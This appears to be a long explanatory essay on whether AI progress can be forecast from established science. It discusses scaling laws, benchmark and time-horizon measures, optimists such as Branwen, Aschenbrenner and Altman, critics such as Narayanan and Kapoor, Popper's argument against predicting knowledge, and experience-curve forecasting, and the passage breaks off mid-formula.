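# Whether AI progress can be predicted from established science

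## What is being predicted when people predict AI progress?

AI forecasting tries to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters use surveys of researchers and betting markets, but they rely most on measured trends, because large AI models have improved fairly regularly as developers have used more computation to build them. Some people conclude that known methods imply further progress, and that forecasters can predict it much as an engineer predicts the load on a bridge. Critics answer that these trends are curves fitted to past results without a settled theory to explain them, and that progress has also depended on discoveries, data and computing power that the curves do not predict. The two sides are often arguing about different things, since a forecast of "AI progress" can have several meanings.

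### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, programs that take in and produce text. The text is represented as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

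In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025.

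Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are on text held back from training. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and would be as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among four options. The loss cannot fall to zero, because no amount of training makes the next word of a sentence certain.

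Reinforcement learning comes later. The model produces answers, and either people rate them or a program checks them. Automatic checking works well for mathematics and code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned a reward. Developers also train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which uses more computation each time someone uses the model.

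OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning from human ratings. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the model's exam results mainly to pretraining, because it did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation when the model is used. A forecast of pretraining loss therefore covers less of what makes a model good than it did in 2023.

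### How researchers measure ability

Most people care about downstream ability, meaning what the finished model can do, rather than loss for its own sake. The usual measure of downstream ability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives one to three years as the usual time before a benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them.

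Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistics come from educational testing, where they allow comparisons between students who sat different exams, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The procedure uses overlapping results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. By October 2026 the top score was 169, shared by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

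A time horizon measures AI progress in a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 works at a stretch. GPT-5's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

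Both measures have limits that matter for forecasting. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 19-point gap between GPT-5 and the leading models of October 2026 equals nearly four doublings, which would put their horizon at about 32 hours. But METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its estimates were already imprecise below that limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

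The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons estimated from index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the figure upward, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A forecaster can therefore predict the measured horizon correctly and still be badly wrong about the length of tasks AI can complete in ordinary work.

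### Five objects of prediction

People may predict whether an ability is possible at all, the next model's loss, its score on a known test, which new abilities it will have, or the date of a milestone. GPT-4 is a good case for distinguishing these, because OpenAI recorded some predictions before training finished and a well-known outsider also made one.

In mid-2022 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school students, without training it specifically for the questions. Gates evidently thought this was possible, and he was right. A claim that something is possible is modest in that it gives no date, but it is easier to prove than to refute, because one success proves it and no number of failures fully refutes it.

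OpenAI used small models to predict GPT-4's final loss. It trained them in the same way as GPT-4, with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, fitted a scaling law (a formula relating loss to compute) to their losses, and extended the curve. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reported that the final loss closely matched it. Outsiders cannot repeat the check, because OpenAI kept the model's size and training compute secret. The result is still impressive, given how far OpenAI extrapolated.

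Scores on a known test are less directly related to the formula. OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of small Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and predicted an average of the logarithm of the pass rate for each group. The predictions were good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But they covered only problems that the small models could already sometimes solve, which gave OpenAI a trend to extend.

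New abilities are harder to predict. OpenAI's example of a capability that was "hard to predict" was Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome went the other way. Earlier models did worse on the task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Someone extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted an even worse score, and a perfect forecast of the loss would not have corrected them. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and no one predicted it from the smaller models.

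Researchers outside OpenAI had the same difficulty. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described loss as predictable, combined benchmark scores as partly predictable, and the arrival of specific abilities as an open question. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues found that researchers still could not reliably predict when specific abilities would emerge.

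People can also be wrong about when a milestone will be reached, as Gates was. By his own account, in SHRM's *The Age of AI has Begun*, he expected the biology challenge to keep OpenAI busy for two or three years. The company showed him the result that September, with 59 of 60 multiple-choice answers correct. The released version of GPT-4 got the top grade of 5 on the exam, but its predecessor GPT-3.5 had already scored a 4 in OpenAI's tests, which suggests that the milestone was nearer than he thought when he set it. Someone could have used OpenAI's loss curve to predict the loss correctly and still made the same mistake, because the curve didn't show at what loss a model would be able to pass a biology exam.

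Predictions about larger milestones depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Wording matters even within one survey. In a 2023 poll of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year difference seems unlikely to reflect a considered view about technology.

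### Laws, regularities and trends

People on both sides speak of "laws" of AI progress, but some of the things they call laws deserve much more trust than others. Astronomy has a clear example of one kind, the fitted regularity. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's year, T², is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun, r³. He found it by working through observations of the planets and could not derive it from anything deeper.

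Isaac Newton derived Kepler's rule from a law of gravity. He assumed that the sun attracts a planet with a force GMm/r², where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For a circular orbit with period T, that force must equal 4π²mr/T², the force needed to hold the planet in its circle. The planet's mass cancels, leaving T² = (4π²/GM) r³, which is Kepler's rule with its constant explained. Unlike Kepler's fit to the data, the derivation also shows that the rule must hold for Jupiter's moons, with Jupiter's mass in place of the sun's, and that it will be slightly off when another body pulls on the planet. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune by reasoning back from such a discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus.

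A regularity that nobody has derived from theory may still hold far beyond the data behind it, but it is hard to know which ones will. Uranus, which was unknown to Kepler, obeys his rule. It also fitted the Titius–Bode rule, a formula for the planets' distances from the sun, but that formula then overshot Neptune's distance by almost 30 per cent. Both rules had already fitted a newly discovered planet, although only Kepler's had been derived, by Newton.

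Moore's law is different again because it predicts change over calendar time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and predicted that it would keep doubling. The growth lasted for more than 50 years, though Bengio and colleagues put its pace over five decades at a doubling about every two years. Transistors shrank because of the work of engineers and investors, not because time passed, and the trend held for as long as that work continued.

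AI scaling laws are regularities of Kepler's kind, relating a model's performance to the compute, data and parameters that went into it. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates shows a trend of Moore's kind, with a doubling about every seven months in the version Bengio and colleagues cite. Predicting a date from a scaling law also requires a forecast of how fast the inputs will grow. Suppose the law implies that reaching some target loss needs 100 times today's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it recently has for the largest models, the target is just under three years away. If growth slows to a doubling each year, it is more than six and a half years away. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Combined with fivefold compute growth, that would shorten the wait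 to between 1.4 and two years.

The same scaling law is compatible with all of these dates because a curve of loss against compute does not predict which company will use the compute, or when. GPT-4's loss matched the prediction from OpenAI's curve, but that curve did not predict how far the model would be ahead of its rivals. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 was an outlier among them at launch and led Epoch AI's index for about a year.

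Trends over calendar time can also change while compute keeps growing at the same rate. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. METR was nonetheless confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up, with much uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

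## Why do some say that further progress follows from what is already known?

The case for foreseeable progress combines a scaling law with a forecast of its inputs. Getting from there to machines that can do most human work takes two further assumptions, one about methods and one about what the measured performance is worth. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Known learning methods are sufficient, so nobody has to discover a new principle first.
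2. Measured performance is a stable function of the inputs, meaning compute, data and parameters.
3. The inputs will keep growing.
4. The abilities people care about improve as measured performance does.

If all four are true, people can foresee large further gains before anyone has made them.

Supporters rarely set the argument out in steps, but one critic did. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, posted on the forum LessWrong, begins the enthusiasts' argument with the claim that loss would keep falling with scale. The critic expected that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, a prediction that has not held up well.

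### Each premise can fail on its own

A scaling law for loss usually has the form L = aC^(−k), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and k are fitted constants. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) uses a version for language models with a = 2.57 and k = 0.048, measuring compute in petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion operations a second for a day). Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. If the formula continued to hold, a thousand times as much compute would reduce the loss by 28 per cent, to 1.24, and halving GPT-3's loss would take nearly two million times its compute.

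So even if the curve is exactly right, progress could stop because nobody is willing to pay for the next step. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that people would normally take a need for exponentially growing inputs as a sign that an approach was scaling badly. Algorithmic progress lowers the cost but doesn't change the shape of the curve. By the estimates Forethought cites, each year compute grows fourfold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to about a third, so effective compute grows twelvefold. In Branwen's formula, a twelvefold increase lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and a further 11 per cent reduction takes another twelvefold increase.

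The curve could also bend. Branwen himself had suspected, before GPT-3 came out, that the gains were fading.

Even if the loss keeps falling and funding continues, models might also lack something important because it requires a method that nobody has found. Learning a job over several months, as a new employee does, might have required such a method. Or the existing methods might be adequate but improve the wrong abilities, so that models could get steadily better at predicting boilerplate text on web pages without getting better at anything an employer would pay for.

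Someone who gives each of the four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true, and thinks they are independent, should give the whole argument only about 66 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent isn't all a chance of stagnation, because if known methods aren't enough, somebody may invent a better one. The large gains would then still arrive, but they wouldn't have followed from what was already known.

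### What an engineer can work out in advance

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of building things atom by atom, was early to explain how people could foresee technology without foreseeing science. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he held that nobody can predict new scientific knowledge, since knowing a discovery in advance would mean having already made it. But engineers can work out what known physical laws allow, even if nobody yet has the tools to build it.

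Drexler called this exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reproduces a passage in which he compared it to the first phase of ordinary design work, done for a different purpose. The result is a lower bound on what future technology will be able to do. His example was the large rocket. Physicists in the early twentieth century understood rocket propulsion well, but nobody had the engineering expertise and metalworking techniques to build one.

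The rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, shows how much people could conclude from what was already known. A rocket's gain in speed is u ln(m₀/m₁), where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The rocket must therefore weigh about eight and a half times as much full as empty, which is hard but clearly possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty stages on the way up.

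The equation contains no launch date, and Drexler did not think the method could supply one. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing its subject as the "timeless implications of known physical law", which he contrasted with the "time-bound consequences of human actions". According to MIT Technology Review, he nevertheless predicted that self-replicating "assemblers", which would make almost any material one atom at a time, would arrive in a few decades. Forty years after his book, nobody has built one. This shows that his date came from something other than the physics, though it doesn't show that he had the physics wrong.

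People who say AI progress follows from established science claim something like Drexler's kind of knowledge, but on weaker grounds, because scaling laws, like Kepler's laws, are patterns fitted to data. AI forecasters do have one advantage over Tsiolkovsky, a long series of working AI models to extrapolate from.

### The argument from existence

A shorter argument that human-level AI is coming starts from the human brain rather than scaling laws. Brains are physical objects, so matter arranged in the right way can do whatever a brain does. Human-level intelligence therefore breaks no law of nature, and somebody could in principle build it.

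The existence of the human brain is a very strong argument that machines with human-level intelligence are possible. Someone could object that brains rely on a physical process that digital computers cannot reproduce, but even then it would be possible to build an intelligent machine of another kind. People often use the argument to support claims about timing, which it cannot support. Birds showed throughout human history that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but no one could have used them to predict that powered flight would come in 1903. The brain's existence also doesn't show that any particular method will work. It is evidence that some way of learning produces human intelligence, but training a network to predict text may or may not be one.

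Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that existence proofs do help predict when others will build something. Branwen quotes his view that the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be made. Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway there, and that other countries would need only a few years once they knew a bomb was possible. But engineers had just built the bomb with the tools of the time, whereas brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years. For OpenAI's competitors, GPT-3 was an existence proof of Wiener's kind and a much better guide to timing than the brain.

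The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to derive dates from the comparison with brains by asking when enough computing power would be cheap. According to Branwen's summary, he estimated that insect-level prototypes would arrive in the 2010s and the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s. Branwen thought in 2020 that these estimates were holding up, and they look rather good now. But the dates came from the falling price of computation and a guess that computation was what AI lacked.

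### What the optimists have claimed

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is a well-known defence of the guess that computation was what mattered. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat entries built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

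Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as though the amount available to them were fixed. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and a simpler method that uses more computation overtakes it. This is a lesson about which methods to choose. Sutton gave no dates, and he did not say that researchers already had all the methods they needed. He ended by asking for systems "that can discover like we can", which suggests he thought more research was needed to build them.

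A year later, Branwen went further and took GPT-3 as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and it could learn new tasks from a few examples, an ability nobody had designed into it.

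His reasoning about text is the best argument for the premise that a model's abilities improve as its loss falls. He measured loss in bits per character. A model guessing at random needs eight bits for each character. Once it has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters, it needs about five. Learning which words exist brings that down to three or four, and learning which words go together takes it below three. At around two bits, its sentences begin to make sense. He estimates that people need about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model has to stop making mistakes such as describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead. By then it has already learned the easy regularities, so only something like understanding can reduce the loss further.

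The same reasoning shows why the loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. Branwen calculated that a model that always matched pronouns to names correctly would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. A reader would notice the difference at once, but it would be almost invisible on a graph of the loss.

Branwen acknowledged the argument's weaknesses. He had not found it convincing before GPT-3, because the necessary data or compute might have been absurdly large. He knew of nobody who had predicted, quantitatively, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. He also didn't know what larger models would learn, and knew of no one who did. He wondered whether developers would soon be training far larger models on text, images and video, with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. The answer given in an editor's note from October 2025 is "Roughly,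 yes."

The most specific forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He wrote that accepting this required only believing in "straight lines on a graph".

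He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three, and algorithmic progress added about as much. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 10,000 over four years. For the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, which is closer to five years, his best guess was 100,000, with a range from a thousand to a million. He estimated that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was a similar size and compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. Another such step from the high-school student's level would produce something like an expert.

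The counting is reasonable, but the comparison to school grades is much less sound, as he partly conceded. No law relates effective compute to years of schooling, and a model can be well ahead of a student in one subject and behind a small child in another.

Aschenbrenner also relied on a third source of progress, which he could not measure on the same scale as the other two. He called it "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that stop a model from using what it has learned, for instance by letting it reason step by step or use tools. He reported that GPT-4 in its raw form completed 5 per cent of a set of METR's tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20 per cent, and better later training and tools had raised this to nearly 40 per cent by mid-2024. All three versions had the same pretraining, so a curve for pretraining loss could not have predicted these differences.

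This means that he did not really hold that known methods were sufficient. He expected new ones to keep turning up. Individual discoveries look random, he argued, but over the long run they add up to a straight line. On the shortage of training data he used a version of the argument from existence. A student learns a great deal from one mathematics textbook by reading slowly, trying problems and talking to friends, whereas a model skims it, so there must be ways for models to learn more from less. He guessed that the companies would find them. He also wrote that there was a very real chance that progress would stall if they did not, and that his error bars were large, though a few lines earlier he had written, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.)

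Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made broader claims with fewer numbers. In his September 2024 blog post *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had worked and "got predictably better with scale" (The Decoder). He said that humanity had found an algorithm that could learn any distribution of data (VentureBeat) and that "we will solve the remaining problems" (Axios, *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days", which could mean 2030 or the late 2030s, but added that it might take longer (Fox Business, *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*).

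Altman made his firmest statement about methods in *Reflections*, in January 2025, writing that he was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". VentureBeat (2025) noted that he gave no timeline. The claim's meaning also depends on how AGI is defined. Time reports that OpenAI has historically defined it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In *Three Observations* (2025), a month after *Reflections*, Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. A company could build a system that fits this description well before it built one that fits the older definition.

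Altman came closest to making the full argument in *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more appears to bring continuous and predictable gains. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the one before, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. This last observation addresses the problem of cost. If ability grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal step costs a fixed multiple of the last, such as ten times as much, so investors will keep paying only if the value of each step rises at least as quickly. The scaling laws describe loss rather than "intelligence", and Altman moved from one to the other without comment. But he made his conclusions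 conditional on the three observations continuing to hold.

Readers often take these writers to be claiming more than they do. In his notes, for example, Glenn Lockwood read *The Intelligence Age* as indirectly underscoring that scaling laws can predict when language models will reach some definition of AGI. Altman gave a loose date in the essay and praised scaling, but he did not calculate the date from scaling. Sutton gave no date, Branwen would not say what the next model would learn, and Aschenbrenner got his date by combining the curves with a trend in discoveries and a comparison with schoolchildren. None of them showed that established science implies AGI by a particular year. They are partly responsible for the impression that they did, since "straight lines on a graph" is much easier to remember than a paragraph about error bars. Altman himself had to tell AI fans to lower their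 expectations in January 2025, after rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI (Fortune, 2025).

### Where the critics aim

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) divided the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds only that loss falls as a power law of compute. (Branwen used "weak" differently, for the view that researchers still had to find the right algorithms piece by piece.) A curve that flattened out would refute this version, but they considered it uninteresting by itself because loss would not matter if it had no connection with what models can do. The strong version holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argued that nobody can refute it as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model ten times larger shows no new abilities,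 a proponent can still expect them from the next model.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also questioned the argument that abilities should emerge because a model predicts text best by building an internal simulation of whatever produced it. There is some evidence that models build such simulations. Researchers found that a model playing the board game Othello represented the state of the board internally and used that representation to choose its moves. The two accepted this finding but thought it fell well short of showing that lower loss generally brings better simulations. They recommended that researchers register their predictions about specific abilities before training.

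This is a fair criticism of Branwen, who admitted as much, but not of Aschenbrenner. He named an ability and a year, so anyone will be able to tell if he was wrong.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a broader objection in *AI scaling myths* (2024). They agreed that loss falls with striking regularity but denied that new abilities appear with comparable regularity. If models learn only the tasks that their training data contain, more data will eventually add no new tasks, and abilities will level off. They leaned towards that view because models did poorly on tests of unfamiliar tasks. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of mid-2024, but those test results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

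They also doubted that the inputs would keep growing. They argued that there would always be more data but that it would become more expensive, and that customers wanted cheaper models more than smarter ones. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was about as good or better. But they made a large concession to the optimists, who rely on compute more than any other input. They expected training compute to keep rising, because a small model needs longer training to match a large one. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 used 20 times as much training compute as the original Llama model of about the same size.

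Their historical examples are good ones. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, in both cases largely because manufacturers decided that more speed was not worth the cost. Neither change could have been predicted from the earlier trend alone. Airliners still cross the Atlantic at about the speed they did in 1970, but computers kept improving after clock speeds stalled because manufacturers found other ways to make them faster. A forecast of continued growth in computing performance would therefore have been roughly right, even though the same forecast for clock speeds would have been wrong. Language models have so far followed a pattern similar to that of computers, with later training and extra computation at the time of use making up for slower growth in model size.

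Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. This counts against Branwen's strong hypothesis, but Aschenbrenner and Altman could both agree with it, since they expected developers to solve further problems along the way. The two sides disagree about how predictable those solutions are. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality. Each step, from special-purpose machines to programmable computers and eventually to language models that follow instructions, made it easier to get a computer to do something new. They say that an unknown number of steps remain, and that researchers on each step have been terrible at predicting how far it would take them and what would come next. Aschenbrenner thought the steps came steadily enough to extrapolate, while the philosopher Karl Popper had argued decades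 earlier that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

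## Can anyone predict discoveries that have not been made?

Popper made his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against Marxists and others who believed that history follows laws towards a fixed destination. He called this belief historicism. In the body of the book he criticised it as a poor method. In the preface he went further and said that he could refute it "for strictly logical reasons":

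1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Almost everyone accepts that knowledge shapes history, so the argument depends on whether the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper's informal reason for thinking so was that we cannot know today what we will only find out tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet was and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery.

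Popper also published a formal proof, in *The Open Universe* (1982), meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To find out what it will conclude tomorrow, the predictor has to go through tomorrow's reasoning, and by then it is too late for a prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he drew the same conclusion about whole societies, which cannot scientifically predict their own future knowledge. Someone outside the society with a faster computer might be able to predict it, but the society's own computers are part of the society and face the same limit.

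In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used an example from Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense. He included the word "radically" because people described flying machines long before anyone built one, by combining the ideas of a bird and a machine, which they already had.

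MacIntyre also argued that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic. The logician Alonzo Church had proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a rich enough formal system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no program could pick out even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This inference goes too far, because Church only ruled out a procedure that is right about every statement, and a forecaster would be satisfied with being right about most of a list of famous problems.

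In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch used "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can yet know. He pointed out that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they had no view on how likely either was. By his standard, a date for AGI extrapolated from a trend is a prophecy unless somebody can explain why the trend holds, even if many earlier extrapolations proved correct.

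### What the argument leaves open

The wheel example works because anyone who can describe a wheel has mostly invented it. Few inventions are like this. Anyone can describe a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, but finding one is difficult. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people in the early twentieth century who foresaw television without understanding how to make a set. Gates's biology challenge was similar, and Drexler's exploratory engineering went further by showing that a device was possible.

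The argument therefore rules out predicting the content of a radically new discovery, but people can sometimes predict the effects of discoveries without knowing their content. They may also be able to predict the rate of discoveries, just as a life insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. MacIntyre accepted something close to this for science. One of the statistical regularities he thought made social life predictable was that putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. He also thought that people could explain why some periods had produced more discoveries than others. Extrapolating a trend in AI relies on new ideas continuing to come at a fairly steady rate, which Popper's logic does not rule out.

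A Mises Wire article also objects, more directly, that Popper made his key premise true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it, but this doesn't prove that any such knowledge is on its way. The point is correct but of little practical use because, as the article concedes, past discoveries have surprised people so often that more surprises are practically certain. The article's more important objection is that we can know some important things about the future even if we can't know all of them.

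Popper would have agreed with a version of that claim. He wrote in the same preface that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction, and that economists could still test a theory by predicting what would happen under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that science typically makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. A scaling law fits his account rather well because its prediction is conditional on somebody using the compute, though he would have objected to predicting when somebody will use it.

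He also objected to extrapolation in general. Unlike a law, which holds universally, a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so he thought it could not support a prediction. He granted that noticing trends was useful in practice. This is the weakest part of his case, because a trend that can reverse may do so very rarely, and researchers can count how often.

### Forecasting costs without foreseeing inventions

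Researchers who quantify technological progress usually start with one of two formulas. The generalised version of Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology, p, falls by a constant percentage each year, or p = p₀e^(μt), where p₀ is the starting cost, t is the time in years and μ is a negative number. Wright's law instead holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles, or p = aQ^(−w), where Q is total production to date and a and w are constants. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 per cent.

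The second formula comes from the engineer Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. His law originally described gains from practice and had little to do with discovery. Later researchers applied it to products whose designs changed a great deal.

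Wright's law and Moore's law can both be true of the same technology, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out. If total production grows exponentially, as Q = Q₀e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes p = aQ₀^(−w)e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −wg.

Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these laws with several rivals in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using the costs of 62 technologies. For a range of past dates, they made forecasts from the data available then and checked them against what happened next. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind", and that technological progress is forecastable. Nagy and colleagues also found that production tended to grow roughly exponentially, which explains why the two laws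 performed so similarly. In a later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

This matters for AI because the two laws give different forecasts when growth in production slows. Under Moore's law, costs keep falling on schedule, while under Wright's law they fall more slowly. As long as production grows steadily over time, both formulas predict costs nearly equally well, so their past accuracy doesn't show which one to trust after a slowdown.

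Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on Moore's law and asked how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

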